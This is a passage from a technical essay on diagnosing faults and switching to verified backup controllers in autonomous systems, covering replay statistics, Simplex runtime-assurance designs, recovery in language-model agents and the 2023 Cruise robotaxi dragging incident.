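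Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions of cause that handle such cases. They let an investigator change other parts of the situation, or hold them constant, while testing one suspected cause. For example, if the lidar is corrected, the collision depends on the camera, so the camera's error counts as part of the cause.

Testing every combination of corrections gets harder as the number of modules grows. Four modules have 16 possible combinations, including no corrections, while ten have 1,024 and twenty have over a million. Engineers can start by correcting one module at a time and then try pairs. Twenty modules have only 190 pairs. A diagnostic graph can also reduce the number of modules to test before the replays begin.

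### When a correction changes later inputs

A recording shows what the sensors measured while the car was failing to brake. If a corrected output makes the car brake, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the sensors would measure. For example, if the car is travelling at 15 metres a second and the correction makes it brake at 6 metres per second squared, the recorded images will have been taken 3 metres too far ahead after one second and 12 metres too far ahead after two.

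A plain replay can therefore show that the first command changes from "continue" to "brake", but not whether braking would have prevented the collision. To test that, engineers need a simulator that generates new sensor data as the car's path changes. They should first run the simulation without a correction. If the original failure does not recur, the simulation may lack the shadow or reflection that confused the camera.

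Other people also react to the car. A pedestrian who sees it slow down may keep walking or step back, and the simulation has to use one or the other. A result that holds for several plausible reactions is better evidence than one that depends on a single assumed reaction.

The correction must also come early enough. At 15 metres a second, the same braking takes 19 metres to stop the car. Correcting the camera's output when the pedestrian is 25 metres away may prevent the collision, but correcting it at 15 metres is too late. Engineers can start the correction progressively later to find the last moment at which it still prevents the collision. Errors after that moment did not decide whether the car hit the pedestrian, though they may have affected its speed at impact.

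### How many replays it takes

Some failures do not recur in every replay. Messages between programs may arrive in a different order, or a planning program may choose randomly among possible paths. If a failure occurs in only 10 per cent of unchanged replays, one clean replay after a correction is almost no evidence that the correction worked, because nine out of ten replays would have been clean without it.

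If the failure rate is p and the correction has no effect, the chance of n clean replays in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, this is 5.2 per cent after 28 replays and 4.7 per cent after 29, so engineers need 29 clean replays to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure still occurs at its old rate.

| Failure rate without correction | Clean replays needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
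| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The old failure rate is an estimate. If 10 of 100 unchanged replays fail, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 5 per cent, which would require 59 clean replays. A clean series also does not prove that the correction eliminated the failure. If the correction only cut the rate from 10 to 5 per cent, 29 replays would still all be clean 23 per cent of the time.

Testing several modules increases the chance of blaming a harmless one. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 per cent of replays, and engineers correct four modules in turn, running 29 replays for each. If none of the four affects the failure, there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one module will get through all its replays without a failure and look like the cause. To reduce this chance to 5 per cent, engineers would need to run 42 replays per module.

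Engineers can often get by with fewer replays if they control the randomness. Programs usually generate random choices from a starting number called a seed. If one seed always reproduces the failure, engineers can run the replay from that seed with and without the correction. The comparison is less exact if the correction changes how many random numbers the program uses, because all later random choices then change too.

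### Choosing a remedy while the system is running

A control system that must choose a remedy immediately has no time for dozens of replays, so it has to act on a probable diagnosis and then check whether the remedy worked.

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *AURORA*, describe a system in which language models design controllers and redesign them when performance declines. Each controller relies on a simplified model of the machine, built from simulated or measured data. When the machine no longer follows its commands well, the system uses the simplified model's prediction error to choose among three diagnoses:

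| Prediction error | Other evidence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Actuators near their limits or poor stability margins | The controller is inadequate |
| Above 15% | The machine moves in ways the model does not include | The model is too simple |
| Above 15% and rising | The machine moves only in ways the model includes | The model's parameters are out of date |

Depending on the diagnosis, the system adjusts the controller, extends the model, or re-estimates the model's parameters. If the prediction error is between 5 and 15 per cent, the system keeps monitoring, and after more than five unclear periods it reviews the whole design. The existing controller stays in command during a redesign, so the language model never controls the machine directly. A new controller must pass stability checks before it takes over, and the system returns to the last stable controller if the machine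 becomes unstable.

Li and colleagues injected 150 faults into five simulated machines, and the system diagnosed 91 per cent of them correctly. It identified an inadequate controller in 96 per cent of cases but outdated parameters in only 84 per cent. In most of the errors, it misdiagnosed outdated parameters as an overly simple model. The researchers chose the faults to match the three categories, so the test did not measure how the system handles a broken sensor or two faults at once.

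In another of their experiments, the average tracking error across three simulated machines was 6.5 per cent with the full system, 7.2 per cent without the diagnostic step, and 7.1 per cent with no adaptation. Changing the controller without a diagnosis was therefore no better than leaving it alone.

The diagnosis is also slow compared with a failover. In one example, the mass of a simulated part of the International Space Station changed by 20 per cent. The system updated the model 11 seconds later, and performance took about another 14 seconds to recover. This delay may be acceptable when accuracy declines gradually, but a dangerous fault would require switching to a backup much sooner.

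*From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) addresses small devices that run a neural network next to a sensor. If the network becomes less confident, the cause may be a noisy sensor, an unfamiliar input, malicious software, corrupted hardware or an overheated processor. Each cause needs a different remedy, such as switching sensors, changing the model, isolating a program, resetting the hardware or reducing the processor's speed. A device that correctly detects a problem but applies the wrong remedy can leave the fault in place or make it worse.

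Darvishi's design combines measurements from the sensor, network, processor, memory and power supply. It estimates how likely each cause is, then selects a remedy that meets limits on delay, energy use, accuracy and remaining risk. Darvishi injects faults into a prototype to establish which measurements each cause affects. This is the reverse of a substitution test because it introduces an error instead of removing one. After each remedy, the device measures its condition again to check whether it has recovered.

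The value of this last check depends on how often the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose 9 per cent of diagnoses are wrong, as in the AURORA test, and each wrong diagnosis leads to a remedy that does not help. If the check catches 80 per cent of these remedies, fewer than 2 per cent of faults are left with an undetected wrong remedy. However, the check takes time and can also reject a remedy that was about to work.

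### Recovery in language-model agents

A language-model agent completes a task in several steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a database, and software called an orchestrator coordinates these steps. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) presents an orchestrator that detects a failure, classifies its probable cause and chooses a matching remedy. If a tool does not respond, the orchestrator tries again or uses another tool. If the agent sent the tool badly formed data, the orchestrator repairs it, and if a document is out of date, it searches again. A verifier program then checks the result. Limits on attempts, time and cost prevent endless repairs.

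The orchestrator was tested on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools and injected faults. It completed 98.8 per cent of the runs, compared with 94.5 per cent for simply retrying and 93.8 per cent for starting again with a new plan. In a test of its parts, removing the step that classifies the cause of a failure reduced the success rate from 99.3 to 95.7 per cent.

Diagnosis helped most when there was little opportunity to try again:

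| Recovery attempts allowed | Retry | New plan | Diagnose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100% |

With five attempts, retrying worked almost as well as diagnosing. Few control systems have time for five attempts, but the experiment's tasks involved looking up orders and policies, not controlling a machine.

The verifier made no difference to success when tools failed with an obvious error, such as a missing response. When tools returned plausible but wrong answers, it reduced the share of completed runs in which the orchestrator accepted a wrong answer from 17.6 per cent to zero. This result applies only to the kinds of wrong answer that Babu and Agrawal created, in tasks with known correct answers.

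Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Five of the methods in the wrong-answer test could not detect the errors, yet their failure rates ranged from 13.2 to 17.6 per cent. That spread is about as large as the orchestrator's lead over retrying in the main experiment. The lead was clearer when faults were frequent, with the orchestrator succeeding 97.3 per cent of the time and retrying 86.7 per cent.

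Babu and Agrawal also ran a small test in which a real language model chose the tools and wrote the answers, though the tools were still simulated. All three recovery methods completed all 30 of their runs, so the test showed that the orchestrator works with a real model but not that it works better than retrying.

Detecting a problem does not guarantee that an agent can recover from it, and *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) treats detection and recovery as separate properties. At each step, the paper's monitor compares the expected evidence with the evidence the agent finds. It squares the difference, divides by the normal variance, and averages the result over three steps. An average above a threshold triggers a remedy, such as using another tool or returning to an earlier state. The agent counts as recovered when the average falls to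 85 per cent of the threshold.

The experiment used 120 question-answering episodes of 30 steps each, with a disturbance that began at step 5. The threshold was the 95th percentile of normal behaviour. Each episode contains 28 three-step averages, so if that percentile applies to each average, a normal episode would exceed the threshold 1.4 times on average. An alarm at some point in an episode is therefore weak evidence of a disturbance.

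The definition of recovery also has limits. An agent can settle into a steady state in which its expectations match the evidence but its answer is wrong, and Or states that stability does not imply correctness. Or's average recovery time includes only the episodes in which the agent recovered, so an agent that recovered quickly from a few disturbances and never from the rest would have a short average.

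## Switching from a learned controller to a simpler backup and back

Diagnosing a fault can take longer than the machine can safely wait, and the diagnosis can be wrong. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered in the 1990s, lets a system switch controllers before anyone knows what went wrong.

The design has three parts. A learned controller, or any other controller too complex to verify, normally drives the machine. A simpler backup does the job less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. A monitor decides which controller's command reaches the actuators. The backup can be as simple as a fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling the aircraft and then pulling up.

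The same steps repeat in every control period:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the machine's state one period later if it carries out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the predicted state is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe.
4. If it is, the command goes to the actuators. If not, the monitor discards the command and the backup takes over from the present state, which is still inside the region.

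Checking that the next state is free of collisions is not enough, because a collision may already be unavoidable. For example, no controller can prevent a crash if a car is one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres a second.

### A braking example

Suppose the backup brakes a car at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act. At speed v, the car needs a distance of

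v²/(2 × 5) + 0.3v.

At 20 metres a second, this distance is 40 + 6 = 46 metres. The recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance in which the nearest obstacle is at least as far away as the distance calculated for that speed.

Now suppose the car is 49 metres from an obstacle and the control period is 0.1 seconds. The monitor's decision depends on the command that the learned controller proposes:

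| Proposed command | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 20.0 m/s | 47.0 m | 46.0 m | Allow |
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 20.3 m/s | 47.0 m | 47.3 m | Switch to the backup |

In the second case the backup takes over at 49 metres and stops the car with 3 metres to spare.

If the system tested the learned controller for 0.5 seconds before switching, the car would travel another 10 metres, so the test would have to start 56 metres from the obstacle. Allowing for the test lowers the car's maximum safe speed even when nothing is wrong. On a road where the sensors can detect obstacles only 50 metres ahead, the car could drive at up to 20.9 metres a second without the test but only 18.7 with it.

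The calculation depends on an accurate model. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 73 metres to stop. A monitor still using the dry-road braking rate would switch 46 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 13 metres per second.

### Whether the cause matters

The monitor switches to the backup based on the machine's state, regardless of what caused the problem. Fog, a flipped bit in a weight, the wrong model version and an attacker's printed patch can all make a network propose acceleration towards an obstacle, and the monitor rejects the command in each case. Safety does not depend on a diagnosis if the machine never leaves the recoverable region and the backup can recover it from anywhere in that region. The same argument covers faults that nobody has thought of, which a diagnostic table cannot include.

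*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports experiments on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which the specified safety properties held even when attackers manipulated the neural controller's inputs.

But the argument assumes that the monitor knows the true state. Suppose a faulty lidar reads 10 metres too far, so it shows 46 metres when the obstacle is 36 metres away. The backup takes over 10 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres a second. Switching to the backup doesn't help, because the monitor and both controllers share the faulty sensor. The system has to find and disconnect that sensor, which requires the comparisons and residuals that Simplex seemed to make unnecessary.

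The formal guarantees exclude this case by assumption. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that both controllers can access the machine's full state, and *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every sensor works. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled machines, concludes that Simplex does not address false sensor signals or timing faults. Its claim about timing is too broad, since the pendulum monitor that Nesti and colleagues built also checks for late commands. But the same angle sensors supply their pendulum's network, backup and monitor, so the claim about sensors does apply there.

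Diagnosis also helps determine when to switch back. If fog caused the trouble, the learned controller can take over again when the fog lifts, but if one of its weights has changed, it will still be faulty even in clear conditions.

### Three ways to compute the switching condition

The braking formula is short because the backup does only one thing. Most machines need a more general method.

A barrier certificate is a function of the state that shows that the backup cannot let the machine become unsafe. For the car, once the brakes act, one such function is

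B = d − v²/(2a),

where d is the distance to the obstacle and a is the braking rate. During braking, d falls by v metres each second. The speed falls at the rate a, so v²/(2a) also falls by v metres each second, and B stays constant. When the car stops, v is zero and B equals the remaining distance. If B was positive when braking began, the car therefore stops before the obstacle.

Engineers do this proof once, and the monitor then only has to evaluate a function. In the microgrid experiments, conditions derived from a barrier certificate triggered the switch to the backup only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. But a good certificate is hard to find for a complicated machine, and one that covers only part of the recoverable region makes the backup take over too early. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies a related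 method to a set of backups that run at different sampling rates, so the system can choose among them and stay within a resource limit.

With online reachability, the monitor computes during operation all the states the machine could reach. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second and its braking rate is uncertain, between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second squared. The car will stop between 36 and 44 metres after the brakes act, and the monitor allows a command only if every distance in that range is safe. Because the calculation uses current conditions, it does not need a margin that covers every road and load the car might meet.

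The monitor may not be able to compute the reachable states accurately within one control period. The set of these states often has a curved shape, and fast methods enclose it in a simple one, such as a box. The box includes states that the machine cannot reach, and this excess grows with every step of the prediction. More exact shapes take longer to compute.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute recoverable regions before operation for a wheeled robot that has to stay within one metre of a planned path. They divide the possible bends into narrow ranges of curvature and compute a region for each range. During operation, the monitor finds which ranges lie ahead and allows only states that lie in the regions for all of them, so on a gentle left bend it does not have to account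 for a sharp right one.

The method relies on a forecast of the curvature that covers the longest time the backup might need to recover. If the forecast is too short, the robot could meet a bend that the check left out. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The researchers report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and that the monitor also protected it from a controller trained to imitate recorded driving.

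Predicting one period ahead was enough when the simulated robot followed the same equations the monitor used. For a more realistic simulator, Jäger and colleagues had to find by experiment how far ahead the monitor should predict, then checked the result on the real robot.

### Stored commands instead of a verified backup

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not need a verified backup. The backup proposes a complete sequence of commands that starts with the learned controller's next command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. For a car, the sequence could be "hold speed for one period, then brake to a stop".

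The monitor simulates the sequence. If the simulated car stops in time, the monitor stores the sequence and the car carries out the first command. In the next period the backup proposes a new sequence. If the new sequence is unsafe or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and the car continues with the stored one, whose next command is to brake. The learned controller regains control as soon as the monitor accepts a new sequence.

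Both controllers can therefore be wrong without endangering the car. The system starts with a safe sequence, and the monitor replaces it only with another that it has found safe, so a safe sequence is always available. This requires the monitor to be correct and its model of the car to be accurate.

The researchers tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The backup used neural networks that give advice on avoiding collisions and were designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

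| Number of aircraft | Closest distance, networks used directly | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks kept the aircraft safe but intervened unnecessarily, sending them on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended paths.

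In the 15-aircraft case, the separation was only half a foot above the limit. That margin is acceptable in a simulation where the aircraft follow the monitor's own model, but not in gusty air. The limit does include a reserve, since a near collision means a distance below 500 feet.

Computing time could also be a problem. Mehmood and colleagues simulated a single aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop. At that speed, simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses a new command every two seconds. Simulating a minute ahead for each check would need faster code or several processors.

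The methods differ mainly in when the computer does the work:

| Method | Before operation | In each control period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier certificate | Find and prove a function | Evaluate the function | May switch too early |
| Online reachability | Model the machine and its uncertainties | Compute the reachable states | May not finish in time |
| Regions for each context | Compute a region for each range of conditions | Combine the regions that apply | Needs a forecast of conditions |
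| Stored commands | Find one safe starting sequence | Check a new sequence | Needs an accurate model and enough computing time |

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues made these choices for a pendulum and a rover that they built. The pendulum switches to its backup, whose command is proportional to the deviation from balance, when the instability index reaches 1. It returns to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the deviation, the pendulum must first come back to about a third of its deviation at the switch to the backup.

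When the experimenters pushed the pendulum hard, the network's commands made it less stable. The backup controller returned it towards balance, and the network then resumed control.

This monitor checks only the present state, partly for lack of time. The slowest measured response from the network took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period. A slightly slower response would arrive late and could trigger the backup even if the command was correct.

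On the rover, the backup at first only limits the network's speed. As the rover gets closer to a wall, the limit falls from 1.5 to 1 metre a second, and in the closest zone the rover stops. A person then has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The experimenters tested the zones in front of the rover by driving it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres a second.

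They made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. They considered the smaller zones sufficient because the network could not command more than 1 metre a second. But the monitor's safety margin then depends on the component it is supposed to guard against. The simulated attack that doubled the network's commands removed this speed limit, and one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at 2 metres a second.

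### When the fault is in perception

A monitor that checks the distance to an obstacle first needs to know that the obstacle is there. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues extend, gives this task to a conventional lidar program. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least

kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, the program would detect any obstacle at least half a metre high within 40 metres. With the brakes from the earlier example, the car could then drive at up to 18.5 metres a second and still stop in time.

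If the learned detector misses such an obstacle, the safety program brakes the car to a stop. But the program has no data on where the lanes are, so a vehicle parked beside the road can trigger the same full stop as one in the car's path.

Synergistic Simplex reduces these needless stops by giving the safety program the lane positions that the learned system detects. The program brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores one further away. Designers of safety systems normally prohibit such use of unverified information.

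Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety program may use a learned output if neither that output nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other. The program may not use an output on which the detector depends. For example, a learned step that prepares the lidar data might wrongly delete a pedestrian. If the detector and the safety program both use the prepared data, both miss the pedestrian.

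The guarantee covers faults in obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails as well, the new link can increase the risk. Suppose a lane error causes an accident half the time and an uncorrected obstacle error causes one 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a lane error misleads the safety program half the time. When both detectors fail, the chance of an accident is:

- 90 per cent without a safety program;
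- 50 per cent with a safety program that ignores lanes;
- 70 per cent with one that uses the detected lanes.

It therefore matters how often both detectors fail together. In the tested system, one neural network produces both the lane positions and the obstacle list from the same camera and lidar. Neither output feeds the other, so the pair meets the proof's condition. That condition does not rule out every common cause of failure, and a low sun or a corrupted weight could still affect both outputs.

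When the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the design can also avoid a stop by having the safety program send the planner the violated limits, such as an obstacle's position, and request a new plan. The safety program overrides the planner only if the second plan is also unsafe. At 20 metres a second, each tenth of a second of replanning adds 2 metres to the switching distance.

The two links ran in different simulators because the driving network in the first could not accept external limits. The tests of the lane link used static obstacles, clear daylight and no other traffic, and assumed correct lane detection. The lidar took two scans a second, so a car at 20 metres a second would travel 10 metres between scans, the same distance as during the half-second test in the braking example.

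### Conditions for return

In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed out of service until a person enabled it again. That is cautious, but it can leave a machine on a slow backup long after the danger has passed.

Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for an automatic return to the learned controller. The first uses a simulation in which the learned controller drives the machine for a number of steps from its present state. The controller returns if the monitor would not have to intervene. The second requires the machine to be well inside the recoverable region.

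They use the second condition for a simulated rover. At its top speed of 0.8 metres a second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to brake, plus safety margins of 0.21 metres. The backup therefore takes over when an obstacle would come closer than 0.41 metres, and the network returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover takes at least half a second to cover the 0.4-metre difference, so the difference serves the same purpose as a minimum dwell time and prevents the controllers from alternating in every control period.

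Jäger and colleagues also have to prevent rapid switching among several backups. During a recovery, their monitor may switch to another backup only if that backup has a shorter maximum recovery time. Because the list of backups is finite, this rule makes the number of switches finite.

Phan and colleagues propose two conditions for returning to the learned controller, but neither identifies the fault. A simulation that gives the network the correct state will not reveal a dirty camera, and a rover far from any obstacle may still have a corrupted weight in its network. Returning while the fault remains is not necessarily unsafe, because the monitor can intervene again, but the machine may keep switching between controllers without completing its task.

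### Learning while the backup drives

Some controllers can adapt after a fault, but they have limited time to do so. A car travelling at 20 metres a second towards an obstacle 100 metres away reaches the 46-metre boundary in 2.7 seconds, and the backup must take over if the controller has not recovered by then. The language-model system AURORA took 11 seconds to update its model of a space station, so a car would need its backup long before such an update finished.

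Once the backup is in command, retraining the learned controller can take longer. In Neural Simplex, the network continues to propose commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation computes what each command would have done, and a training program penalises those that would have taken the machine outside the recoverable region.

The simulated rover made 10,000 runs, and the backup took over in 456 of them. The network received about 71,000 training updates while the backup was in control. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run if the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

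| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

At first, more runs ran out of time, so the network became safer partly by making less progress. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement would probably be smaller in a new layout.

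If the backup corrects a network's mistakes during training and the network isn't penalized for them, it may never learn to avoid them. In a separate experiment with a simulated pendulum, the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one from the backup and trained the network on the replacement. The resulting networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with a penalty for their own bad commands did so in none.

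Retraining can correct only errors that appear in the simulation. It also changes the weights, so engineers have to update the checksums and known answers that the system uses for self-tests. The monitor has to stay after retraining, because eight unrecoverable commands in 1,000 runs would be far too many for a car.

### Planning the return

Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Simplex*, treat the two directions of switching differently. A switch to the backup has to be fast, so a trained model compares the two controllers' expected speed and collision risk in the present conditions. For a return, the system can plan ahead, because the backup is already driving. It simulates possible changes in weather, traffic and sensor condition over the next three stretches of road and scores each choice of controller:

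score = speed − collision risk − 0.5 × switching penalty.

The penalty increases with the number of switches already made. It applies only to returning to the learned controller, so it cannot delay a switch to the backup. Other rules prohibit returning at intersections, on roundabouts and during lane changes.

The planner also uses a partial diagnosis. One monitor detects blocked cameras, and the simulated futures distinguish lasting sensor faults from temporary ones. Planning took 0.38 seconds on average with 100 simulated futures, though the main tests used 500. A car at 20 metres a second travels almost 8 metres in 0.38 seconds. That delay would be serious when switching to the backup but matters little when returning to the learned controller.

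The researchers tested Dynamic Simplex in a driving simulator, with 30 runs on each track. Without sensor faults, it switched between controllers much less often than a system that always chose the one with the better immediate score. When they permanently blocked the centre camera, the learned controller on its own collided in every case. Dynamic Simplex completed the tracks faster than the backup alone or a system that never returned control, and its median safety score was the highest possible on every track.

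However, the median doesn't show how poor the worst runs were, since up to 14 of the 30 runs could have scored lower without changing it. The forward switch also relies on a trained model rather than a proof, and Luo and colleagues assume that engineers would add verified safety conditions in real use.

The backup also had the advantage of a simulated camera that gives the correct class of every object in view, so blocking the learned controller's camera did not affect the backup. A real backup with an independent camera would avoid the shared fault but would make its own errors.

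### Switches that an attacker provokes

An attacker who cannot make a protected car hit anything may still be able to stop it. When a thrown cardboard box triggered the rover's emergency stop in a test, the rover could not move again until a person released it. A printed patch could similarly hold up a car by making its network output a dangerous command whenever the car passes the patch. The monitor would correctly switch to the backup each time, so the car would stay safe but make little progress. The microgrid result does not rule out such an attack, because safety properties can hold while an attacker keeps the system on the slower controller.

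If the backup can only stop, switching to it may not be safe. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway can be hit from behind, so designers have to account for following traffic when they define the recoverable region. An attacker gains less from triggering the switch if the backup can drive slowly to the side of the road.

Rules against rapid alternation can help an attacker. If a system allows three returns an hour, an attacker who provokes a few switches can keep the learned controller out of use for the rest of that hour. The penalty in Dynamic Simplex could have a similar effect, since every switch makes the system less likely to return to the learned controller. Without a limit, the attacker could instead cause repeated switching.

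The system therefore needs to record where and when each car switches to its backup. If many cars switch at the same junction, the cause is probably something in the scene. If one car switches at many places where others do not, engineers should examine that car. Comparing these records takes too long to guide the switch itself, but it can help decide whether to return control to the learned controller.

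*Systemization of Knowledge* describes another defence, BFT++, in which the backup receives each input slightly later than the primary controller. If an input crashes the primary, the system can remove it from the queue before the backup processes it. This would have suited the UK flight-planning failure, in which one flight plan stopped both systems. It suits a camera network less well, because an attacker's patch usually produces a plausible wrong output, not a crash, and the next image contains the same patch. At 20 metres a second, a delay of 0.1 seconds would also leave the backup working from measurements taken 2 metres further back.

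## Fallback in cars, aircraft and spacecraft, and what the rules require

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its last resort is usually to stop. The engineering association SAE International calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition" in J3016, its document on the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. The term means only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible. Safety is also outside J3016's stated scope.

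A car can reach this condition by stopping in its lane or by pulling over first. Stopping in the lane is quick but leaves the car in traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must rely for several more seconds on its steering, map and perception of nearby people, and a fault in one of these may be the reason it has to stop.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 that evening, one of them was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, with no passengers, and a Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the next lane. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's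 driver fled.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Koopman combined their reports into one timeline, which includes these events:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 miles an hour |
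| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, then tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi begins to pull over, with her underneath |
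| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour and seriously injured her.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains why the taxi moved again. After a collision, the software chose whether to stay still or pull over based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, it chose to pull over because it had wrongly registered a side impact. Cruise later added that a map error had contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognise this.

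The software misjudged the impact because it relied on its faulty record of where the pedestrian was. She was so close that the taxi's body partly hid her from its lidar. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

### Which step failed

The taxi took 0.53 seconds to command braking after the pedestrian entered its lane, and in that time it covered about two-thirds of the distance to her. Cruise says that the taxi "unavoidably struck her", but according to Exponent's analysis, which Koopman cites, immediate braking would have avoided contact. A human driver could not have reacted that fast, so whether the impact was avoidable depends on whether one compares the taxi with a human driver or with what its own brakes could do.

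The software detected the collision and stopped the car, but it got the location of the impact wrong and did not test its conclusion before starting to pull over a twentieth of a second later. It also did not establish that pulling over was safe, which would have required knowing where the pedestrian was. The faulty tracking therefore affected both the original driving and the choice of fallback, much as one faulty sensor can cause errors in both a controller and its backup.

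A hardware self-test would not have helped, because Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman treats the accident as a reminder that designers must account for functional insufficiencies as well as defects.

Unlike the steering system with its 200 milliseconds, the stationary taxi had time to wait. Remote assistance staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Suppose p is the probability that a person is trapped, H the harm from moving in that case, and S the cost of blocking the lane when nobody is trapped. Moving is better only if

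pH < (1 − p)S, or p < S / (S + H).

If H is 10,000 times S, the car should move only if the chance that someone is trapped is below about 1 in 10,000. The software had just braked for a possible pedestrian, so the chance was far higher.

Staying still is also risky, because another vehicle may hit a stopped car. Cruise had faced criticism for taxis that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. He recommends that after any detected collision, the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is known, including anyone who might be under the car.

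According to Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software could have moved the taxi as much as 100 feet. The taxi made its final stop sooner because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor. The mistake did no harm because stopping was right for both a failed sensor and a trapped person, whereas pulling over was right only if the software had correctly identified the collision.

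### The recall and the rest of the fleet

Every Cruise taxi ran the same collision software, so any of them could have had the same accident. According to Luu's notes, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked the next day whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. The driverless taxis kept running until 26 October.

By then the California Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the accident. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. In those meetings, Cruise staff played the full video or tried to, with connection problems in three of them, but did not point out the car's second movement.

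Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles in November, after about three weeks of reviewing driving data and running simulations. It reported that the taxi would have stayed still with the updated software. The recall addressed the response after a collision but did not address the late braking before it. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was investigating a wider problem, after two reports of crashes with pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks.

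The account of the cause comes largely from investigators Cruise paid, and much of Exponent's report is redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports are as favourable to Cruise as possible. The facts most damaging to the design, such as the twentieth of a second between stopping and moving, are more credible because they come from these reports.

### How Waymo checks a learned planner

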